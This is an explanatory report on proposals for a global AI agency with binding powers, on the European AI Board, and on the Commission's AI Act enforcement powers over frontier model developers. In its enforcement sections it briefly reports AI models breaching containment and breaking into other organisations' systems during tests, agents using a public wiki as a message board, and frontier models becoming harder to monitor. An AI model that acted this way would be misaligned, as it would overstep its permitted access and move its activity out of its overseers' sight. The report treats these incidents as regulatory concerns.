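# A global agency with binding authority over advanced AI, and the European AI Board as a model for it

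## What a global AI agency with binding authority would be

A global AI agency is a proposed international body with authority over advanced artificial intelligence. If that authority were binding, governments and companies would have a legal duty to obey the agency's orders, such as an order to hand over a model for testing or hold back its release. No such agency exists as of December 2026, but political interest is growing. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN member states to explore an international institution. It would set standards, convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of ability, and enable verification that states and companies do what they have agreed to do, but the signatories did not ask for it to have the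 power to give orders.

The European Union is a natural place to look for an example, because its member states already share one AI law, the AI Act, which binds companies directly. The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, only advises on how to apply that law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to enforce it against the developers of the most capable models.

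### Which AI systems are at issue

Most AI would fall outside such an agency's authority. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because this set of models changes, a law needs a rule for deciding which ones count, and there are two main candidates.

One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run. But compute thresholds become outdated. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.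 At that rate, a developer could match an existing model four years later with a hundredth of the compute, and a threshold that nobody had lowered would miss the new model.

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what a model can do. A rule applies once tests show that the model has a given level of ability, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack unaided. This is closer to what people worry about, but the results come late because the model must exist before anyone can test it, and a weak test can miss an ability the model has.

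### From advice to binding decisions

International bodies influence governments and companies with varying degrees of force. The weakest form of influence is advice, which the recipient is free to ignore. For example, in 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out that fewer than a quarter of them went on to work with UNESCO on putting its policy tools into practice, and that the rest faced no consequences.

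A standard is an agreed specification of how to do, build or measure something. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gives the example of a plane that can fly from New York to Geneva without new safety audits, because both countries apply the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Many standards are formally voluntary, but they gain force when a legislature writes them into law, or when ignoring them makes a company lose customers or landing rights.

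A treaty duty is an obligation that a state accepts towards other states. It often binds people and companies only after each state has turned it into domestic law. For example, if two countries agree to accept each other's driving licences and one breaks the agreement, a tourist's government can protest, but the clerk at the car rental desk will follow local law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took the treaty route with its convention on AI. Roberts and colleagues saw more promise in the convention than in voluntary principles, but noted that states have historically been slow to ratify the Council's conventions.

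A binding decision is one that its recipient must follow by law, and it can apply to a single case. For example, a food inspector makes a binding decision by ordering a restaurant kitchen to close. The owner can appeal the order but cannot simply ignore it. For frontier models, the equivalent would be an order to a named company not to release a named model.

In an intergovernmental body, states cooperate but each keeps the right to refuse. A supranational body is one to which states have transferred power, so it can bind them without each one's consent to each decision. The European Union is the best-known example. An owners' association in an apartment building works in a similar way. If it votes for a new roof, an owner who voted against it must still pay, because buying the flat meant accepting the association's rules. An AI agency that could issue orders binding even on members that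 object would need to be supranational, at least for those orders, and this is a large part of why the proposal is so contentious.

### The argument for acting above the national level

The argument for a global agency starts with the effects of AI crossing borders. People in one country use models that a company trained in another, and a criminal can launch an AI-assisted cyberattack against a hospital on a different continent. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. Even if a government regulated every domestic developer perfectly, a model built carelessly abroad could still harm its people.

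Companies can also relocate to avoid stricter rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this regulatory arbitrage as one of the problems that countries find harder to tackle without strong international coordination. The problem is less serious when a rule applies to sales, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules wherever its head office is. Roberts and colleagues described how EU regulation shapes company behaviour internationally for this reason. But a rule about sales gives a government little control over a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally, or that somebody steals before release.

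Governments also fear slowing down alone. Suppose two countries have equally advanced AI companies, and both governments would rather everyone spent six months testing each new model than nobody did. A government that skips the tests gives its companies a six-month lead if the other requires them, and keeps its companies from falling six months behind if the other skips them too. Skipping looks better either way, so both countries end up with the outcome that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023, according to Ho and colleagues, who expected the pressure to grow as AI advanced.

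The dilemma is not inevitable. If a government expects an untested model to harm its own population first, it has a reason to test the model regardless of what its rivals do. Ho and colleagues accepted that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers, but thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult.

These points support different amounts of authority. Cross-border harm is a reason to share information and agree on safety standards, and the threat of relocation is a reason for common minimum rules. Neither obviously requires an agency that can give orders. The case for binding authority rests mainly on each government's fear that it will slow down alone. A government with that fear wants assurance that its rivals are restrained too, and a promise they can drop at any time provides little.

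Fairness is a separate concern, and it is a reason to give whatever body governments create a broad membership, rather than strong powers. The UN report found that seven countries were party to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. Those initiatives still affect people in the 118 countries.

### The case for national rules and coordination

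The main counterargument is that national rules, plus better coordination between existing institutions, may be enough. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings Institution piece about a leaked draft of the UN report, Kerry (2024) argued that AI requires global cooperation, but that this is not the same as global governance. Kerry also argued that small groups of like-minded countries had moved faster than a body of 193 members with very different interests could. The examples included a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of large democracies produced and a 53-nation group endorsed, and the government institutes for testing AI that several countries set up after a summit in Britain.

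Roberts and colleagues criticised the idea of a central agency itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it benefited from a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons that does not exist for AI. An AI agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it. A central mandate might also be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. Finally, they argued that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make it possible to control nuclear material. This last objection is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because training a frontier model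 takes a great many specialised chips. By 2023, as Ho and colleagues recorded, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales to China of certain AI chips and the equipment for making them.

International coordination has drawbacks even when it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists constraints on national sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between governments with different priorities. An agency with binding authority would presumably make all of these worse.

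Still, the record of looser arrangements is not encouraging, and some of the best evidence of this comes from their defenders. Roberts and colleagues reported the poor follow-up to the UNESCO recommendation and conceded that actors in a decentralised system may shirk or break their promises, as governments and companies have done with climate pledges. Kerry's examples show that governments can agree quickly on codes and testing institutes, but not that a code would hold back a company with a risky model and a rival close behind.

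Which side is right depends largely on what causes the harm. If most of it comes from particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing, each country can regulate those uses as it sees fit, and differences between countries do little damage. But if one unsafe frontier model could cause disaster far beyond the country that built it, everyone's safety depends on the least careful country, and coordination among the rest is not enough. It also matters how many countries can build such models. Roberts and colleagues thought an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be sufficient to mitigate the key risks because the capacity to develop and regulate AI was so concentrated. The most telling evidence would be whether governments keep their own safety rules in force when a competitor gains by ignoring them. Coordination may suffice if they do, but the argument for an outside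 authority becomes much stronger if they waive the rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats national regulation and an international agency as steps that reinforce each other. An agency probably could not carry out its decisions without competent national regulators.

### How the idea arose in 2023 and 2024

The best-known calls for an agency came in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They were more about the AI people expected in the future than the models that existed then.

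In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than human-level systems. Any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. The authority would not regulate less capable models or questions such as what an AI may say. They suggested that companies first adopt such rules voluntarily and that individual countries follow.

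The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took up the theme within weeks. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) relayed a report in The Times that his office was considering a London-based authority modelled on the IAEA. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation and announced a summit, but he did not call for an agency.

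On the day of that speech, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). A month later, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These bodies have very different powers, and the climate panel assesses science but has no inspection role, so his support for "an entity" left open how much authority it would have. He also acknowledged several difficulties: powerful models were already publicly available, AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

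Guterres then convened an expert advisory body, whose terms of reference included the functions, form and timeline of a possible agency. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend one. The members had found in their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They proposed lighter measures instead, including a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a small AI office within the UN. The Secretary-General presented the panel, a group of 40 people led by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

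The advisory body's members wrote that states might need an institution with enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They named possible triggers, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They added that, given the speed of AI, waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, which is in tension with their own decision to wait. Their list of functions for a future agency includes setting standards, verifying compliance and coordinating emergency responses, but no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

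The industry has not held to OpenAI's proposal either. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wanted a single US-led standards body. In September, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the heads of major AI firms were asking the UN to regulate AI.

### The decisions a designer has to make

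Anyone who wants to turn the idea into an institution has to settle a series of questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. What can the agency borrow from the EU, given that one EU body advises on AI and another enforces the rules?
2. What tasks should the agency have, and which AI systems should it cover?
3. Which institutional model suits those tasks?
4. How do its decisions become binding: who joins, how do members vote, and which court hears disputes?
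5. How does the agency check compliance, and what happens when a state or company refuses?
6. How soon would it have to exist to be of use?
7. Which governments would agree to it, and on what terms?

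## What the European AI Board does and does not decide

The European AI Board can only advise, so its value as a model for a global agency depends on what it achieves through advice alone and on how much it relies on the bodies around it.

### Who sits on the Board and how it votes

The European Commission's text of *Article 65* of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires each member state to designate one representative to the Board for a three-year term, renewable once. States must choose someone with enough authority at home to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act. One of the representatives chairs the Board. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer.

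The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, also attends. It has no vote, but it provides the secretariat, convenes the meetings and prepares the agenda. Under the Board's rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024), it also drafts the minutes and chairs the sub-groups, which examine specific issues and report back. Members can change the agenda at the start of a meeting, but the AI Office probably still has more influence over the Board's work than its lack of a vote suggests.

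Article 65 requires the Board to have two standing sub-groups. One is for market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check AI systems already on sale. The other is for notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify certain AI systems before sale. The Board can create others as needed.

Article 65 sets only one voting threshold, a two-thirds majority (18 of the 27 states) for adopting the Board's rules of procedure. Those rules contain the voting rule for ordinary decisions. Each state has one vote. The Board tries to reach consensus, but any member can ask for a formal vote. A proposal then needs a simple majority of all members, or 14 votes, so being absent has the same effect as voting against.

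When the Board decides in writing, the rules treat silence as agreement, so states that take no part help a draft pass, whereas at a meeting they make it harder to pass. If 13 states support a draft opinion, four oppose it and ten take no part, the draft fails at a meeting with 13 votes but passes in a written procedure with 23.

Governments took a long time to agree on how to choose the Board's chair. The 2024 rules rotated the chair every six months and gave the Board until 1 January 2026 to choose a permanent method. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that a plan to elect the chair had stalled. The Board endorsed new rules in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). It will elect its chair for two years, and the new rules will first apply at a meeting expected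 in March 2027.

### The Board's fifteen tasks

Article 66 gives the Board a general mission, which is to advise and assist the Commission and the member states so that they apply the AI Act consistently and effectively. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*, a law firm's copy of the text, has fifteen tasks under that heading, lettered (a) to (o). The July 2026 amendment did not change them. They fall into three groups:

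| Kind of task | What the Board does | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating: (a), (b), (d) and (f) to (k) | Helps national authorities work together, shares expertise, brings administrative practices closer together, promotes AI literacy, and cooperates with other EU bodies and foreign authorities | Mainly national authorities, with help from the Commission |
| Advising: (c), (l) and (m) | Advises on applying the Act, including its rules on general-purpose AI models, on guidance documents and on international matters | The Commission and member states |
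| Giving and receiving opinions: (e), (n) and (o) | Issues recommendations and written opinions, comments on alerts about general-purpose AI models, and receives member states' views on them | Mainly the Commission |

None of these tasks lets the Board order a company or a state to do anything. They are described with verbs such as "assist", "support" and "contribute". The Board comes closest to enforcement through its role in joint activities by market surveillance authorities. For example, if regulators in several countries wanted to investigate the same recruitment software, the Board could support a joint investigation, but only with the agreement of the authorities concerned.

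The Board's role in decisions about frontier models is similar. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classifies as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may belong in this category. The Board can then give the Commission an opinion on the alert, but it can't demand or block a classification. The Commission decides how to classify the model, and *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can also start the process without an alert.

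The amendment did affect the Board through other articles of the Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Board must adopt recommendations on promoting AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to work with AI systems. The Commission must also take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses codes of practice, which are voluntary guides to complying with the Act, and when it prepares guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk AI systems after sale. "High-risk" is the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses and products, such as recruitment software and medical devices. Presumably, the Commission can disagree with the Board's opinion after considering it carefully, but cannot ignore it.

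### What the Board has done since 2024

The rules require the Board to meet at least twice a year. The European Commission lists ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, with two in 2024 and four each in 2025 and 2026.

Representatives of 26 of the 27 member states attended the Board's third meeting, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). They compared their plans for national authorities and discussed several problems, including a shortage of resources and difficulty finding technical experts. The AI Office's safety team then briefed them on recent developments in AI, and many members wanted to work with the team more closely.

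At that meeting, the Board adopted several proposals, all by consensus. One was an agreement on joint efforts to explain the AI Act and help companies comply with it. Others set terms of reference for sub-groups, created a sub-group to review the rules of procedure, and admitted an observer to an existing sub-group. The secretariats of two European Parliament committees had asked to observe Board meetings, and the Board left that request for further analysis. Several members asked for more consultation of member states, and for longer consultation periods, on the guidelines and other documents that the AI Office was preparing. These requests suggest that the Commission was leading the work and that some governments felt they had too little time to influence it.

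Other meetings combined the application of the AI Act with industrial policy. The Board's first meeting discussed both (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI*, 2024). At the second, Malta, Finland and Slovenia described their national approaches to AI governance (European Commission, *Second meeting of the AI Board*, 2024). The October 2025 meeting focused on a new EU strategy for getting more industries to use AI, according to ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership. At the seventh meeting, members discussed a draft code, to which governments had contributed through the Board, on labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). The November 2026 meeting covered industrial AI and road tests of autonomous vehicles, as well as AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

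The Commission's website lists six documents that the Board has endorsed. Three are about technical standards, and a fourth answers common questions about how the AI Act fits with EU law on medical devices. The other two confirm that codes of practice are adequate for showing compliance with the Act, one for developers of general-purpose AI models and one on labelling AI-generated content.

The two code assessments matter most, because they confirmed that following the code is an accepted way for companies to show compliance. The Commission also issued its own opinion on each code. Both assessments came before the July 2026 amendment took effect. The Commission is now responsible under the Act for assessing codes, with the Board's opinion as an input.

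Of its listed tasks, the Board has been busiest with coordinating national authorities, discussing the Commission's plans and preparing guidance. None of the six documents is an opinion on an alert about a general-purpose AI model, which is unsurprising because the panel that issues the alerts had no members until June 2026. The Board therefore has little track record in the area most relevant to a global agency.

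### The scientific panel, the advisory forum and national authorities

The scientific panel provides independent expertise on general-purpose AI models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Its members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel supplied questions, which the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic in requests for information. The requests concerned incidents in which AI models had breached containment, meaning that they got out of the restricted environments in which the companies were running them.

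Companies, universities and civil society groups can advise the Commission and the Board through the advisory forum. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) reports that the Commission selected the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (European Commission) reports that members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views. The AI Office suggested AI companions and AI agents as topics for the forum's advice.

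These bodies are connected mainly through meetings and shared support from the AI Office. Forum representatives can attend the Board's sub-groups as observers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the chairs of the Board and the scientific panel spoke at the forum's meeting in November 2026, and leaders of the panel and the forum spoke at the Board's meeting two days later. The panel and the forum began work only in June 2026, almost two years after the Board.

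Unlike these advisory bodies, national authorities can enforce the law. They supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. If a company sold unsafe recruitment software in Spain, a Spanish regulator would normally deal with it. The AI Act therefore depends on 27 governments setting up competent regulators, and many were late in doing so.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), although some of the others may have had regulators in place without completing the notification. Ireland passed the law creating its central coordinating authority only in July 2026 (Ireland's Department of Enterprise, 2026).

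The EU's main rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They cited delays in setting up national authorities and in producing technical standards and guidance. The Board had discussed national preparations as early as March 2025, but it could only encourage governments to hurry.

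### The Board as a template for a global agency

Some of the Board's strengths would carry over to a global body. Every member state has a seat and an equal vote, which would be a large change for the 118 countries that had no part in the initiatives the UN examined. Governments with few AI specialists can learn from the AI Office and from each other. Countries outside the EU can also take part. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers, and the AI Office can admit others if the Commission and the Board agree.

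The Board can also help get rules applied more consistently without giving orders, because its members coordinate regulators at home. If they agree on how to interpret a vague phrase in the AI Act, they can pass that interpretation on to those regulators. Novelli and colleagues called such officials "double-tasked" because they work for a national government while taking part in EU networks. The researchers expected closer ties between national and EU-level agencies to make the application of EU rules more uniform.

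But the Board's voting system may be acceptable to governments mainly because its votes don't bind them. If Germany loses a vote, it has no duty to follow the resulting opinion. A large country would be much less willing to accept the same rule if a majority of smaller ones could stop one of its companies from releasing a model. EU governments needed until late 2026 to settle how to choose the chair of an advisory committee, so agreeing on binding votes would probably be much harder.

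Copying only the Board would also leave out most of what makes the EU's system work. The Board helps to apply a law that already binds companies in 27 countries and is backed by EU treaties and courts. A global board without a comparable legal system would have no common rules to apply, and governments could ignore its advice, as most of them ignored UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It would have no secretariat unless its founders created one, and unlike the Commission, it could not inspect or fine companies.

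The EU could have let the Board take binding decisions, as it did with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators. But even with a binding vote, people would still have to investigate companies and prepare cases. Novelli and colleagues compared putting the EU's executive work on AI inside the Commission, in separate agencies, or in a combination of the two, which they preferred. All three options rely on a permanent organisation for daily supervision, which a committee that meets four times a year could not do alone.

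## How the European Commission enforces rules on AI developers

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models and requires it to assign the work to its AI Office. A national regulator that needs help with a model can only ask the Commission to use its powers.

Most of the supervision is informal. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's formal powers to enforce them took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office discussed with developers how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission still describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, and its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

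### The steps from an alert to a fine

A full case has five steps, although the Commission can act without an alert and can stop at any point.

| Step | Who decides | What starts it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk in the EU, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Nothing formal at this stage |
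| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | The Commission needs to check compliance, or the panel makes a justified request | Ask for more time |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the Board; the Commission decides what access to demand | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Ask for more time, or object to the experts |
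| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission | The Commission finds them necessary, for example after a worrying evaluation | Offer its own commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | The company broke the rules or refused to cooperate, intentionally or through negligence | Reply to the findings, see the evidence and go to court |

EU law also lets a company challenge in court any Commission decision that binds it. Article 94 of the AI Act adds safeguards from EU product law, which require the Commission to give reasons for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, to hear the company first.

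According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the scientific panel's members, currently 31 of 60. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then use its powers after informing the Board, but it isn't required to act. Companies that have built products on another developer's model can also report that developer to the AI Office through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and people who work with a developer can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

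The Commission can request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers can reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for errors.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody has accused the developer of breaking a rule. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to demand access to the source code, the servers that run the model and its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's employees have. It can also make the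 developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which presumably makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare a model for them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. The Commission must check whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they had a contract with that developer or any other in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

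*Article 93* describes three kinds of corrective measure that the European Commission can require of AI developers. The Commission can require a developer to meet its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would be easier for a model that runs on the developer's servers than for one that customers have already downloaded.

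Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request, so in practice the request is an order. A developer can avoid an order to reduce a risk by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

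Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps the fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

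The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### A developer that refuses access

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU, and the scientific panel comes to suspect that the model can attack hospital computer systems unaided. A case might run as follows:

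1. In a vote of the panel, 31 of the 60 members support an alert to the AI Office.
2. The Commission informs the Board and asks the developer for its safety test results. The developer sends a summary that leaves out the tests of cyberattack ability.
3. The AI Office consults the Board about an evaluation. The Commission then demands the same access that the developer's own safety researchers have, within 30 days. The developer asks for an extension, the Commission decides that a delay would harm the investigation, and the deadline passes without access.
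4. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The developer replies within 21 days that access would put its trade secrets at risk.
5. The Commission rejects the argument and imposes a fine. Because 3% of €20 billion is €600 million, which is more than €15 million, the maximum is €600 million. The actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the refusal.
6. The developer asks the Court of Justice to cancel the fine.

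A fine of €600 million is only about 11 days of this developer's turnover. A company that expected its next model to put it far ahead of its rivals might decide to pay. The cap is harsher on small developers, because the €15 million figure applies to any company with an annual turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of that amount.

Refusing access would also benefit the developer, because the Commission can require it to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and without access there may be no evaluation. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to restrict sales, either under Article 93 or through interim measures. This is a stronger threat than a fine. If a quarter of the developer's turnover came from the EU, losing that market would cost it €5 billion a year, more than eight times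 the maximum fine.

Daily penalties would be another way to pressure a developer that keeps refusing. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in explaining how to set the amount, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its power covers only fines. The founders of a global agency would do well to state explicitly whether it can impose daily penalties, because a company has less reason to change its mind once it has paid a one-off fine.

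### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change these powers over models. While EU legislators were still negotiating the amendment, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the proposed delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

The amendment was meant to change the supervision of AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The Commission proposed it partly to centralise more enforcement in the AI Office (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). When enforcement began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) set out who enforces the rules on banned practices and on labelling AI content. The AI Office enforces them for AI systems whose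 provider also makes the underlying model, and for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems.

If a model developer offers its own chatbot in the EU, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot. If a Spanish start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority normally supervises the chatbot. This division saves the largest developers from dealing with 27 regulators over one product and means that the people who investigate the product also know the model, but it adds to the AI Office's workload.

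### The first four months of enforcement

The powers took effect shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through the legislature, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

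It is unclear how far the complaint holds. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Euractiv coverage, including *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, suggests that OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack, though possibly after the blog post. Either way, the AI Office depended on the company to tell it what had happened.

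The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Accounts that give the date as 29 August are wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dated to the last weekend of August.

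More than 30 companies around the world received requests, but not all of them got the same questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes one set about copyright, which went to more than 30 companies, and another about safety, which went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered:

- protection against the theft of models, by people or by other AI systems;
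- the access that developers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how developers monitor the use of their models after release.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some. In September it was still unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests, according to KIberblick's German-language article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

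More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when it had arrived. KIberblick noted that the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. On 11 September, Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

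By mid-October the Commission had moved from dialogue to formal requests with OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

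The AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. By that date, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine.

It is too early to tell whether the system works. The Commission followed its plan to talk first and use formal powers when talking proved insufficient, and the companies have had reason to take its questions seriously. But if proceedings open in January, that will be about six months after the July incidents, with the preliminary findings, the company's reply and any appeal still to come. That pace might be acceptable for punishing a breach, but it would be far too slow for stopping a dangerous model. This is why the power to order interim measures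 matters so much, though the Commission has not yet announced any use of it.

### How much 36 people can check

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers were about to take effect. Some time before August, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The two sources may be counting the same unit in different ways. Either way, the team is small, with roughly one person for each company that received a request in August.

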